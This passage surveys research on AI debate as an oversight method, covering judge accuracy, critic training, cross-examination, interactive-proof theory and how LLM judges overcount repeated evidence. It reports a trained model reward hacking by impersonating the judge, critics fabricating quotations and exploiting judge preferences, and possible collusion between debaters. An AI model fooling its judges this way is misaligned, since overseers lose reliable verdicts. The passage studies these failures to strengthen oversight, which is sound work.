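| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
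| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes for debate over consultancy, including the gpt-oss pair on mathematics. But all three judges did worse on mathematics with a one-sided defence than with the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 with the defence, 0.746 with a debate and 0.750 with no speeches, so adding an opponent only undid the harm from the defence. For a developer deciding whether to add a debate, the solution alone is the more useful comparison. By that standard, debate helped substantially in three pairings and modestly in a fourth.

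### How much the judges really checked

The follow-up also casts doubt on the judges' independence. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The gpt-oss and smaller Qwen judges showed the same pattern. Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably rubber-stamping a critic that was better than they were, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves.

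Surprisingly, the larger Qwen judge had verified the solution in 98% of the debates reviewed. One explanation is that a model can work through a critic's counterexample, write out the steps and still reach the conclusion the critic was arguing for. The reviewers also looked only at correct verdicts, so their figures do not show what the judge did when a critic misled it. Part of the fall in recall may not be due to deference, since problems the critic gets wrong are likely to be hard for the judge too.

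Instructions to check can also lower a judge's score. The original prompt told judges to trace through an example and to treat the author's defence as biased. Removing these and two related instructions raised the Qwen judge's score in consultancy from 0.692 to 0.774. Elasky and colleagues also looked at debates where the judge switched to rejecting a solution after reading the rebuttals. It tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes, and use them to overrule both debaters.

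A reader of the follow-up raised two objections. One was that a judge can score higher on macro-F1 by dividing its verdicts more evenly, and debate might encourage this without making the judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right solutions and on wrong ones. The gains in the three original successes were still 13 to 14 points in balanced accuracy, and 8 to 11 points in plain accuracy.

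The other objection was that a critic who may agree with the solution is not an opponent, so the experiment tested a grader with an assistant rather than a debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that their version is collaborative. A judge can benefit from such a critic's opinion without understanding the reasons for it, but would have to assess the reasons if the critic always objected.

### Training against a judge who can read everything

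Training tends to produce a critic that always objects. Kenton and colleagues studied this in their 2026 experiments on mathematics problems, where the judge sees the whole problem and solution. The model they trained was in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

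The researchers compared debate with two other training methods. In one, the same judge rewarded the model's solutions without a critic. In the other, a program rewarded solutions whose final answer matched the known one, which gave an approximate upper limit on what training with a judge could achieve.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, a form of reward hacking. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, although the researchers never retrained the judge. The judge could read everything the model had submitted, but it repeated the model's steps and accepted unjustified claims.

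With a critic, the judge went through the solution and the objections step by step, and its verdicts kept about the same reliability for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with known answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two. Kenton and colleagues give more weight to the fact that accuracy then stayed near its peak. On a task without known answers, a developer could not tell when accuracy had begun to fall and training should stop.

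The two-point gain comes from only eight training runs: four with debate, three without a critic and one with known answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate also took longer to reach its peak.

The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. It was instructed to be an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Some of its objections identified steps missing from the solution, while others were quibbles about wording. In a separate account of the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. They accept that it may lie,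 since developers would discard its speeches after training and keep only the model's ability to write solutions.

Dishonest criticism does more damage when the judge is weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and easily swayed the judge. The judge could have exposed an invented quotation by checking the solution. A judge that has the source still needs a quote tool if it will not or cannot look things up.

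Letting the solver reply to the critic helped when the judge was handicapped. The judge focused more on the mathematics, and the model became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, a reply brought no advantage. Elasky and colleagues' finding that a single critique is enough may therefore hold only for judges that can detect a bad critique, or for critics that have not learned to write one.

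The whole result depends on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without that limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long speeches, but a limit that short may prevent it from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic using the known answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. They have not established whether this was because the judge was too hard to persuade or because its votes were too erratic to learn from. They tested only mathematics with checkable answers, whereas debate is meant for work whose answers nobody can look up.

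Other training experiments have had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent project with a similar design and easier mathematics problems, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. In another project, which selected the best of several speeches instead of training the models, adding a critic helped, but improving the critic along with the solver added little. By contrast, in Kenton and colleagues' own early runs, critics that did not learn alongside the solver brought no improvement over having no critic. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models in a related game with an estimator as the judge, and report misaligned incentives despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory.

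### When the judge can rely on the log

These experiments suggest that giving Alice and Bob's judge access to the log is useful but not enough to make the verdict sound. The judge has to open rows 418 and 1,903 and compare the names, rather than repeat Bob's claim that they differ. If the judge is an AI model, developers can test beforehand whether it checks the rows by giving it critics that cite them wrongly and counting how often it notices.

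Bob must also be better than the judge at finding faults in an analysis, or his directions will help little. Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring this advantage before relying on a debate. Developers could plant errors in some analyses, leave others sound, and compare how well Bob and the judge tell them apart. Bob must also try to win. Kenton and colleagues note that even in theory, debate gives an accurate verdict only if both sides do their best, and that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. Bob's effort also won't help with a mistake that he, Alice and the judge all make.

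The judge must be able to carry out the check correctly. Anyone can see that two given names differ, but deciding whether the deletions could have produced the rise in earnings takes some statistics. A judge who doesn't know enough statistics may do better to rerun the analysis with the records restored than to reason it out unaided.

Even then, the judge has examined only the rows Bob selected, and has only his word for the figure of 140 different people. But with the whole log available, the judge can choose some records without his help. If Bob's figure is right, a random sample of ten deleted records should include six or seven people who differ from their supposed duplicates. If his two rows are the only mistakes, there is a 91% chance that the sample will include neither of them.

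## What the debaters may know about the judge, and when

Suppose the judge draws the random sample of ten deleted records and compares each with the earlier record it matched. Three of the pairs have different given names, so the judge notes that about 30% of the deletions removed records that were not duplicates. But one of those pairs is Margaret and Peggy, and another is William and Bill. Peggy and Bill are common short forms of the other names, so perhaps only one of the ten deletions was wrong.

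If Alice and Bob never see the notes, neither can point out the mistake, and the verdict rests partly on it. If they see the notes, Alice can correct the mistake, but both debaters also learn what persuades this judge. Alice might then explain away every difference in names as a nickname or a typing error. Bob might stop defending his figure of 140 and talk only about given names.

The judge could show the debaters only the notes they need to correct a misreading, which are the ten record numbers and how the judge interpreted each pair. The notes could leave out that the judge is leaning towards Bob, since Alice would mostly learn from this how hard she has to argue.

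Knowing which way the judge leans can still help honest debaters, because they can skip points the judge already accepts. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models an arbiter who can decide on prior beliefs alone or hear from two parties, each of whom can slant the evidence at a cost. Neither party testifies when the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expects, and when it strongly favours one party, only that party testifies.

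Secrecy also gives the judge only limited protection, because a debater trained on thousands of verdicts has already learned the judge's general preferences. Kenton and colleagues' critic, for example, learned from its rewards alone that long speeches won. Secrecy can still hide details specific to the case, such as which ten records the judge will look at, but these need to stay hidden only until the debaters have made their claims.

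### Committing before the check

Suppose that before the judge draws the sample, Alice has to label each of the 212 deleted records "same person" or "different person". Bob's figure is right and 140 of them are different people, but Alice labels all 212 "same person". The chance that ten random records include none of her 140 false labels is about one in 76,000. Knowing that the judge will draw ten records and compare the names doesn't help her, because she doesn't know which ten. If she did, she could label those ten correctly and label the other 202 "same person".

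After the draw, the judge has little reason to keep the sample secret, because Alice can no longer change her labels. She can now see the record numbers and the judge's notes, explain about Margaret and Peggy, and argue about what the records show.

A sample is much less likely to catch errors when there are only a few. If only 20 of Alice's labels were false, ten random records would include none of them 36% of the time. Bob can help because he also has the list and can point to a false label. The judge should also pick the records with a random-number generator, since a debater who knows the judge's habits might guess which ones the judge would choose. The order of events matters in the same way when the check is a question to a person instead of a look at the log. Some theoretical protocols check claims this way by drawing fresh samples from a human-judgement oracle, which stands for what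 a human would answer when asked a small question.

### Private and public coins

Computer scientists studied a simpler version of this problem in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier tosses coins to decide what to ask. The coins are called private if only the verifier sees the results, and public if the prover sees them too.

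*Lecture 12* (Sudan and Sastry, 2003) uses a standard example with two networks of points joined by lines. The prover claims that the networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points in one would produce the other. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which network it was. The prover can always tell if the networks are different, but otherwise can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right twenty times in a row.

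This test is useless if the prover can see the coin. But Goldwasser and Sipser (1986) proved, in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, that whatever a verifier can check with private coins, it can also check with public ones, although it may need a different test.

The public test for the two networks relies on counting. Suppose each network has six points and no symmetries, so it can be labelled in 720 distinct ways. If the networks are different, they have 1,440 labelled versions between them, and if they are the same, they have only 720. The verifier announces a random rule that sorts all labelled networks into 2,880 boxes, names one box at random, and asks the prover for a version of either network that falls into it. The prover will succeed about 39% of the time if there are 1,440 versions and about 22% of the time if there are 720. A few hundred repetitions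 are enough to tell the two cases apart.

The prover can see the rule and the box, and can search without limit. But it cannot add to the set of labelled versions, which the two networks fixed before the verifier drew anything. Alice's list of labels plays the same role in the debate about the log.

Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem doesn't justify showing the debaters everything, because a judge's notes and leanings carry information about the case and coin tosses don't. The theorem also assumes a verifier with a reasonable amount of time and memory. *Finite state verifiers with both private and public coins* (Gezer and Say, 2023) finds that verifiers whose memory stays the same size however long the question is can verify more if they hide even a fixed number of coin tosses. Finally, the theorem is about a single prover. When a protocol has several players who cannot communicate, what each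 of them doesn't know can make a large difference.

### Questioning a copy of the opponent

*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate research at OpenAI in late 2019, describes a protocol that uses this kind of ignorance. In their experiments, people debated tricky physics problems in front of a judge who knew less physics, and the dishonest debater often escaped refutation by being vague. In one problem, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floated in a tub. "The iceberg's displacement" could mean the water displaced by the ice alone or by the ice and the air together. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning helped defend the point under attack, and the honest debater could not easily explain the switch in 250 characters.

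Alice could do the same with the word "duplicate". She argues that the 212 records were duplicates, and that deleting duplicates cannot distort a result. If Bob disputes the first claim, she can define a duplicate as a record that matches an earlier one on surname and year of birth, as all 212 do. If he disputes the second, she can define it as a second record of the same person, which is harmless to delete. Neither definition makes both claims true. Asking her what she means helps little if she can see which claim he is about to attack.

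Barnes and colleagues instead let Bob put the question to a copy of Alice as she was just after making the statement, so the copy knows nothing about what happened later in the debate. This is easy with an AI model, which can be run again on the transcript up to that point. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long. Bob may ask it about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, who doesn't have to read the rest.

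If the copies always give the same meaning, Bob attacks the claim that is false under that meaning. If they give different meanings, he shows the judge the contradiction. So Alice does best to settle on one meaning from the start, as if she had written down all her definitions before the debate.

A contradiction shows that Alice did not stick to one meaning, but not that the deletions distorted the result, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Barnes and colleagues address this by telling the judge to assume that at least one debater is completely honest, so a debater caught misleading the judge loses. They accept that this assumption may be false, but think it is enough if honest play beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, because debaters then do best by being honest. However, they worry that in training, such a judge might not reward a model for becoming less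 dishonest unless it becomes completely honest.

Letting Bob choose the answer creates another problem. Language models can give different answers to the same question without intending to deceive. If an honest Alice gives an odd answer 5% of the time, ten attempts have a 40% chance of giving Bob at least one to choose. Showing the judge all ten answers would be fairer. A commenter on the write-up raised a related objection to a version for human teams, saying that a debater could ask a question so obscure that two honest people would probably answer it differently.

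#### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination greatly extends what debate can settle in theory. Irving and colleagues had shown that with the best play on both sides, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Ordinary debate cannot go further, because a computer with enough memory for one transcript could work through every possible debate in turn to find who wins.

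Barnes and colleagues put the limit with cross-examination at NEXP, the class of problems where a computer could confirm a "yes" from a written proof, even if the proof and the checking time grow exponentially with the size of the problem. NEXP includes PSPACE, and most computer scientists think it is larger, though nobody has proved it.

The gain is in checking very long calculations. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a calculation with about a million steps. She states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, and Bob says which half contains an error. They then divide that half in the same way. After twenty rounds they reach a single step, which the judge can check.

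This fails if the contents of the memory are too long to write out in the debate. Alice can only describe them loosely, and after Bob chooses a half she can reinterpret her description so that the error seems to be in the other half. Cross-examination lets Bob ask copies of Alice, as she was at the start of the debate, for single digits of the memory. These copies don't know which half is in dispute, so they can't adjust their answers to it. If they answer consistently, Bob can treat their answers as a record of the whole calculation that Alice made in advance, even though nobody writes it out.

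All this assumes that debaters can handle exponentially large objects and predict each other's answers. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where, and cross-examination cannot help Bob if he doesn't know what to ask. In a debate about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes played both sides and gave the dishonest one an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the flaw.

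Training might also be unstable. Each debater benefits from being consistent with its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game has no stable solution. They report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice but give no success rates.

#### Copies from before the judge's check

The same method can ease the conflict over the judge's notes. Suppose the judge publishes the ten sampled records, and Alice replies that William and Bill are the same person because their addresses match. The judge can ask copies of Alice from before the draw how to tell whether two records belong to the same person. If the copies also mention addresses, she probably did not invent the test to save her case. If they say that only an identity number is enough, the judge has reason to doubt her. This lets Alice see and correct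 the notes, while the copies show what she would have said without seeing them. Nobody seems to have tested this use of cross-examination. It would not reveal a bias Alice acquired in training, because the copies would share it.

### Persuading a judge whose standard is private

Economists have worked out more exactly what a persuader gains from knowing the person they want to persuade. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) model one persuader and one decision-maker, who must say yes or no. The decision-maker's payoff is ω − r for yes and zero for no, where ω is the quality of the offer and r is a standard only the decision-maker knows. The persuader chooses in advance a rule for reporting quality, and the decision-maker knows the rule and draws sensible conclusions from each report.

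Suppose Alice is the only debater and wants the judge to approve her analysis. Its quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the judge's standard is 0.6. If Alice knows the standard, she can recommend approval whenever the quality is above 0.2. The average quality of the analyses she recommends is then 0.6, so the judge has no reason to refuse and approves 80% of the time. A judge who could see the quality would approve only 40% of the time. On average, following Alice's advice is worth no more to the judge than rejecting everything. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016) solve the general case of a known standard in the working paper behind the article.

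Now suppose Alice knows only that the standard is either 0.6 or 0.9, with equal odds. If she could tell which judge she faced, she would win approval 80% of the time from the lenient one and 20% from the strict one, an average of 50%. Because she can't tell, she has to use the same set of reports for both. Her best option is to call about 12% of analyses excellent, with an average quality of 0.9, and 58% good, with an average quality of 0.6. The strict judge approves only the excellent ones, and the lenient judge approves both. Her average approval rate falls to 41%, and the lenient judge now gains something from her advice.

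Alice might ask the judge for the standard and offer different reports depending on the answer. The main theorem of Kolotilin and colleagues is that she gains nothing by this when there are only two possible decisions and payoffs rise linearly with quality. The judge can give whichever answer brings the more useful reports. But in a supplement, Kolotilin and colleagues show that the result generally fails when the decision-maker has more than two options or payoffs are not linear. A judge who may also answer "undecided", or who gives marks out of ten, could therefore lose something by letting Alice ask.

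These results are a good argument for keeping a standard private in a consultancy. They apply less well to debate, because Bob could tell the judge that a particular analysis has a quality of only 0.3. The private standard in the model is also unrelated to the facts in dispute. The ten sampled records are evidence about those facts, and hiding them also prevents anyone from correcting a misreading.

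### Who should gather the evidence

The judge could avoid the whole difficulty by investigating alone. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who does this with one who hears two opposed parties. Shin assumes that the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, but still finds that hearing the parties is strictly better, because the arbitrator can then choose which party has the burden of proof, meaning which party loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

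The earlier example of the survey file, with 60 sound deletions and 40 unsound ones, illustrates this. A judge who finds the file in half of the cases, and otherwise rules for Alice, is wrong in 20. Suppose instead that the judge relies on the debaters, and that Alice has the file in 90% of cases and Bob in 10%, so on average they are as well informed as the judge was. Alice produces the file in 54 of the sound cases and Bob in 4 of the unsound ones. Neither produces it in the remaining 42 cases, of which 36 are unsound. If the judge rules against Alice whenever neither debater produces the file, the judge is wrong in only 6 cases.

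The principle behind this appears in an earlier abstract of the same work (Shin, 1996): each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before, which is not true of the arbitrator's information. In the example, a better-informed Alice produces the file more often, and her silence also reveals more.

But the judge has to know which debater is better informed. If Alice and Bob each have the file in half of the cases, the judge is wrong in 20 cases, the same as when investigating alone. Two copies of one model reading the same log are in roughly this position, so Shin's advantage may be small in the kind of debate developers have in mind. In a later economic model of litigation, Kim assumes that both sides draw on the same source of information and finds that the more accurate procedure depends on the conditions.

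The judge can investigate and still listen to the debaters. American courts let judges use some knowledge of their own, but restrict how they use it. Under Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may accept a fact without proof if it is generally known in the area or if sources of unquestioned accuracy can readily settle it. The rule's drafters, quoted in the textbook section *§ 44.04 Procedural Issues*, held that fairness requires "an opportunity to be heard" on whether this is proper. Rule 605 forbids the presiding judge to testify at the trial, and according to *§ 18.07 Competency of Judge*, courts have extended it to judges who never take the witness stand. In *United States v. Nickl*, a trial judge told the jury he was convinced that a witness had intended to defraud the bank, and the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the conviction in 2005. *Competency of military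 judge as witness*, by the law firm Gonzalez & Waddington, describes a military judge who used his own knowledge of drug use in Germany to conclude that the accused had smoked hashish. He was held to have become a witness, since no evidence at the trial supported this conclusion. By analogy, the judge in Alice and Bob's debate may know that Peggy is short for Margaret, but should let them respond to what the ten records seem to show. The analogy is limited because these rules protect people's right to a fair trial, while Alice and Bob are in the debate only to help the judge avoid mistakes.

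### Questions about the judge's own situation

So far the question has been whether the agent's analysis is correct. That answer is the same for any judge, but the answers to other questions depend on who is judging. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, a debater had to know that the traveller had no valid passport to object that the passport would arrive too late. If the judge asks whether the analysis is good enough to justify paying for more training courses, the debaters need to know the budget, what else the money could buy, and how bad it would be to fund a course that does not work.

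The judge can put such facts into the question, before either debater answers. Both debaters then have the same information, and the judge is committed to what the question says. A judge who has said that the course must raise earnings by at least 5% cannot easily lower the figure later because Alice was charming. Announcing a standard does help a persuader who aims to barely meet it, as in the model of Kolotilin and colleagues, but Bob can point out how narrowly the analysis meets it.

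Values are harder to state in advance. Someone choosing between Bali and Alaska may not know how much she dislikes heat until a debater describes an afternoon in Bali, and it would be sensible to change her mind for that reason. But a debater who knows that she is easily frightened could talk her out of Alaska with stories about bears, and she can't look up her real preference anywhere. She can write down what she cares about before the debate, much as Carro and colleagues asked people for their beliefs beforehand and kept the answers from the debaters. If her preferences have changed by the end, she can ask what she learned that changed them. If it was a fact, such as one about Bali's climate, the other debater can dispute it. If she can't name a fact, she should wait a day before booking.

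## How much a repeated citation adds

Debaters and consultants often quote the same passage more than once, as they did in experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Arnesen and colleagues. The first question is how much more the judge should believe a claim after hearing the same evidence a second or third time. Repetition can also be part of a circular argument, which is a separate problem.

### Evidence that multiplies and evidence that does not

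A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The judge multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio to get the new odds. If a deleted record has a 50% chance of being a duplicate, the odds are 1 to 1. Evidence that is three times as probable if the record is a duplicate than if it is not raises the odds to 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance.

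For two pieces of evidence, A and B, the rule is:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B once A is known

If A and B are independent, learning A does not change the probability of B, whichever answer is true. The last term is then B's own ratio, so the two ratios multiply. If B is an exact copy of A, B was certain to appear once A had, whether the claim is true or false, so the last term is 1 and B adds nothing. *Split the Labor* (2026) describes a way of pooling sources on this principle. It uses the logarithms of the ratios, which add when the sources are independent. It groups sources that depend on one another into blocks and discounts what accumulates within each block.

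Many repeated citations fall between these two cases. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the deleted record in row 57. Line 640 of the log gives the result of an automatic comparison between this record and the earlier one it matched, either "same person" or "different people". The comparison is right with probability 0.8, whichever answer is true. The judge has not seen the line. Alice says it reads "same person", and each time she cites the line, she reports it faithfully with probability 0.9.

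If the record really is a duplicate, Alice can end up saying "same person" in two ways. Either the line is right and she reports it faithfully (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or the line is wrong and she misreports it (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). That makes 0.74 in total. If the record is not a duplicate, the total is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. One citation therefore has a ratio of 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85. For k citations that all agree, each with its own separate chance of error, the ratio is:

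(0.8 × 0.9ᵏ + 0.2 × 0.1ᵏ) / (0.2 × 0.9ᵏ + 0.8 × 0.1ᵏ)

The table starts from even odds, and its last two columns show what happens if the judge treats every citation as independent evidence.

| Citations | Chance that the line reads "same person" | Correct ratio | Correct chance of a duplicate | Ratio if counted as independent | Chance if counted as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2.85 | 74% | 2.85 | 74% |
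| 2 | 98.8% | 3.82 | 79% | 8.10 | 89% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 3.98 | 80% | 23.1 | 96% |

The correct ratio never rises above 4, the ratio the judge would get from reading the line directly (0.8/0.2). Repetition removes doubt about what the line says but not about whether the comparison was right, because every faithful citation would repeat the same mistake. After three citations, a judge who treats them as independent would estimate a 4% chance of being wrong when the real chance is 20%.

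If software has verified the quotation, the first citation has a ratio of 4 and later ones add nothing. The table also overstates how much Alice's repeated citations add, because a debater who misreads a line once will probably repeat the misreading. Bob's agreement that the line reads "same person" would be stronger evidence than her second citation, because he has good reason to expose a misreport. But even his agreement cannot raise the ratio above 4, because it only confirms what the line says.

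To get a ratio above 4, the judge needs evidence that could be right where the comparison is wrong, such as the identity numbers in the original survey file. Suppose the file is also right with probability 0.8, its errors are unrelated to the log's, and Alice cites each source once with the same reliability as before. The two ratios multiply to 8.1, which gives an 89% chance of a duplicate, higher than any number of citations of line 640 could give.

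Ludwig Wittgenstein made the same point about memory in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone unsure of a train's departure time tries to check it by picturing a page of the timetable. If that picture cannot itself be tested, it cannot confirm the first memory. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. If the first copy were smudged, a second would show what the paper had printed, but it would not reveal a reporter's mistake.

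### What counts as a repeat

Two citations of the same file can be separate pieces of evidence. Bob's rows 418 and 1,903 both come from the log, but they concern different people. A typing error in one given name would not affect the other, so for most purposes the rows count as two pieces of evidence. But if a fault in the agent's code had shuffled the whole column of given names, both rows would mislead the judge. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, therefore define a shared origin relative to a particular claim. Two articles can rely on the same measurement for one claim and on separate work for another.

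In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate the cases in between, using the same kind of model as the example in row 57. Each source may be wrong, and so may each report of it. They set the reliability of a single report at 0.65 and vary the correlation between the reports' errors. They measure what each report adds on a logarithmic scale where an independent report counts as 1. The second agreeing report adds 0.53 and the third 0.18 when the correlation is 0.3, and 0.24 and 0.03 when it is 0.6. The citations in line 640 have a correlation of about 0.53, so Alice's second citation adds about 0.28 as much as her first, and her third about 0.04 as much.

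### How people count

People often ignore this kind of overlap. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to estimate unknown numbers from several reports. In one version, the same underlying estimate had gone into all of the reports. On a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it, the median score was 0.68 when the reports overlapped and 0.05 when they did not. Higher payments for accuracy barely lowered the median for overlapping reports (0.65), but it fell to 0.00 in a simpler version of the task.

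Most participants could do the calculation but approached the problem the wrong way. Drawing their attention to the separate estimates behind the reports changed their answers a lot. So a judge who hears line 640 cited three times may need only a reminder that all three citations lead to the same line. The medians are rough, because each version had about 47 participants and answers varied widely within most versions.

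Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, asked whether people consider why sources agree. In four experiments, participants were as confident in a conclusion when every report relied on the same original source as when the reports drew on several independent ones. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* describes later research showing that the illusion weakens when people understand that the original sources worked separately. Participants in the 2019 study may have had some reason for their confidence in repeated reports, because a writer who repeats a source may have checked it first, and that check is new evidence. Alice's second citation adds evidence if she has rerun the comparison in the meantime, but then she should cite the new run.

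A judge can also count the same evidence twice, first when reading it alone and again when a debater cites it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines her own information with an AI's as if the two did not overlap. The overlap hurts her in two ways, because the AI gives her less new information and she gives the shared part double weight. Alice and Bob's judge risks this mistake after reading line 640 alone and then hearing Alice cite it.

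### How language models count

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables with conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. The models generally preferred a table from a government office to one from a social media account. When the social media table appeared twice under the same account name, all 13 models switched to it, and the probability of its answer rose by about 30 percentage points on average. When the table appeared once with two different accounts named above it, the probability rose by only about 6 points, and the models still preferred the government table.

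This is backwards, because a second account might have been independent evidence and deserved some weight, while a second copy from the same account deserved none. The models seem to have responded more to the amount of text on each side than to the number of sources. However, they had to choose an answer without reasoning step by step, so the experiment may overstate this effect for a judge that reasons.

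Breaking one source into pieces can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues gave four small models the same 160 words from one document as either one record or four. The wording and order stayed the same, but splitting the text into four records moved the models 10 to 33 percentage points further towards the answer the text supported. Alice could likewise quote one long log entry in four pieces to make it look like four findings.

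*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models on a task closer to a judge's work, deciding whether claims were true or false. The claims were about invented people, so the models had little to go on except the news reports in the prompt. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the false claims after one report, but 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. For the small Llama 3.2 model, acceptance rose from 6% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the false claims after a single report, so copies could not raise its rate much further. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 64% to 76%, was not statistically significant.

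When phi4 could answer "unsure" as well as true or false, its acceptance of the false claims still rose from 33% after one report to 96% after three copies, so the forced choice does not explain the result. The models were not simply adding up reports, because with ten copies phi4's acceptance fell back to 50% and Llama's to 44%. The variety of outlet names also mattered. Three copies from a single outlet persuaded phi4 62% of the time and never persuaded Llama.

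Some newer models can weigh repeated reports almost perfectly when given the necessary numbers. Shao and colleagues gave models 2,976 problems that stated how reliable each source was and how closely its reports depended on it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in almost every case. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three fully dependent reports as 2.9 independent ones, when they were worth exactly one. GPT-6 Luna instead gave the reports too little weight and often just repeated the starting probability.

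A judge in a real debate has no such figures. Opus and Sol both matched the exact answer in all 998 cases when they had the numbers. When the researchers withheld most of the numbers and described the dependence in words, Opus matched it in only 319 cases and Sol in 435. Nobody could have worked out the exact answer from the words alone, so the lower scores don't show that the models double counted. But they do make the near-perfect scores weak evidence about how the models would weigh Alice's citations.

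In a debate, repetition may also affect what the judge pays attention to. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests, from some cases, that models that debate one another before grading an answer organise their discussion around an argument made early and often, and stop reconsidering the grading criteria. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a courtroom debater who deliberately organises the discussion around an opening reason. The debater answers each piece of opposing evidence, but always asks whether it is enough to displace that reason, and returns to it at the end. A judge could give the opening evidence its correct weight and still consider everything else only in relation to it.

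### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to make debaters give a line number for every factual claim about the log. Software can then show the judge each line once, along with who cited it and why. The quote tool of Michael and colleagues did part of this by listing the quoted passages in story order, but their experiment did not test double counting. Schuster and colleagues provide some indirect support, since their models mostly kept their original preference when the evidence appeared only once.

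The software should merge repeated evidence but keep new arguments about it. For example, Alice may cite line 640 first to show that row 57 was a duplicate, and later to show that the agent had checked its work. The software should also avoid merging evidence from separate sources. When Liu and colleagues combined passages from four such sources into one record, the passages lost 9 to 32 percentage points of influence, about as much as splitting a single source had added.

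Comparing line numbers does not catch every repeat. If the agent's summary on line 900 takes its result from line 640, Alice can cite both lines even though they rest on one comparison. Someone has to trace the summary to its origin and tell the judge. Metales and colleagues tested whether this information helps by adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The note made no significant difference to phi4 or Llama. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, true or false, although it had accepted most of the false claims when given a single report without a note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was untrue. A plain table of outlets and original sources reduced Flash's acceptance rate from 100% to 49% and Llama's from 71% to 42%, but phi4 ignored the table too.

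Another remedy is to tell the judge to ignore repeats. Schuster and colleagues found that such an instruction weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore a model's original preferences. Training one small model further and prompting it to consider the sources reduced the effect by up to 79%.

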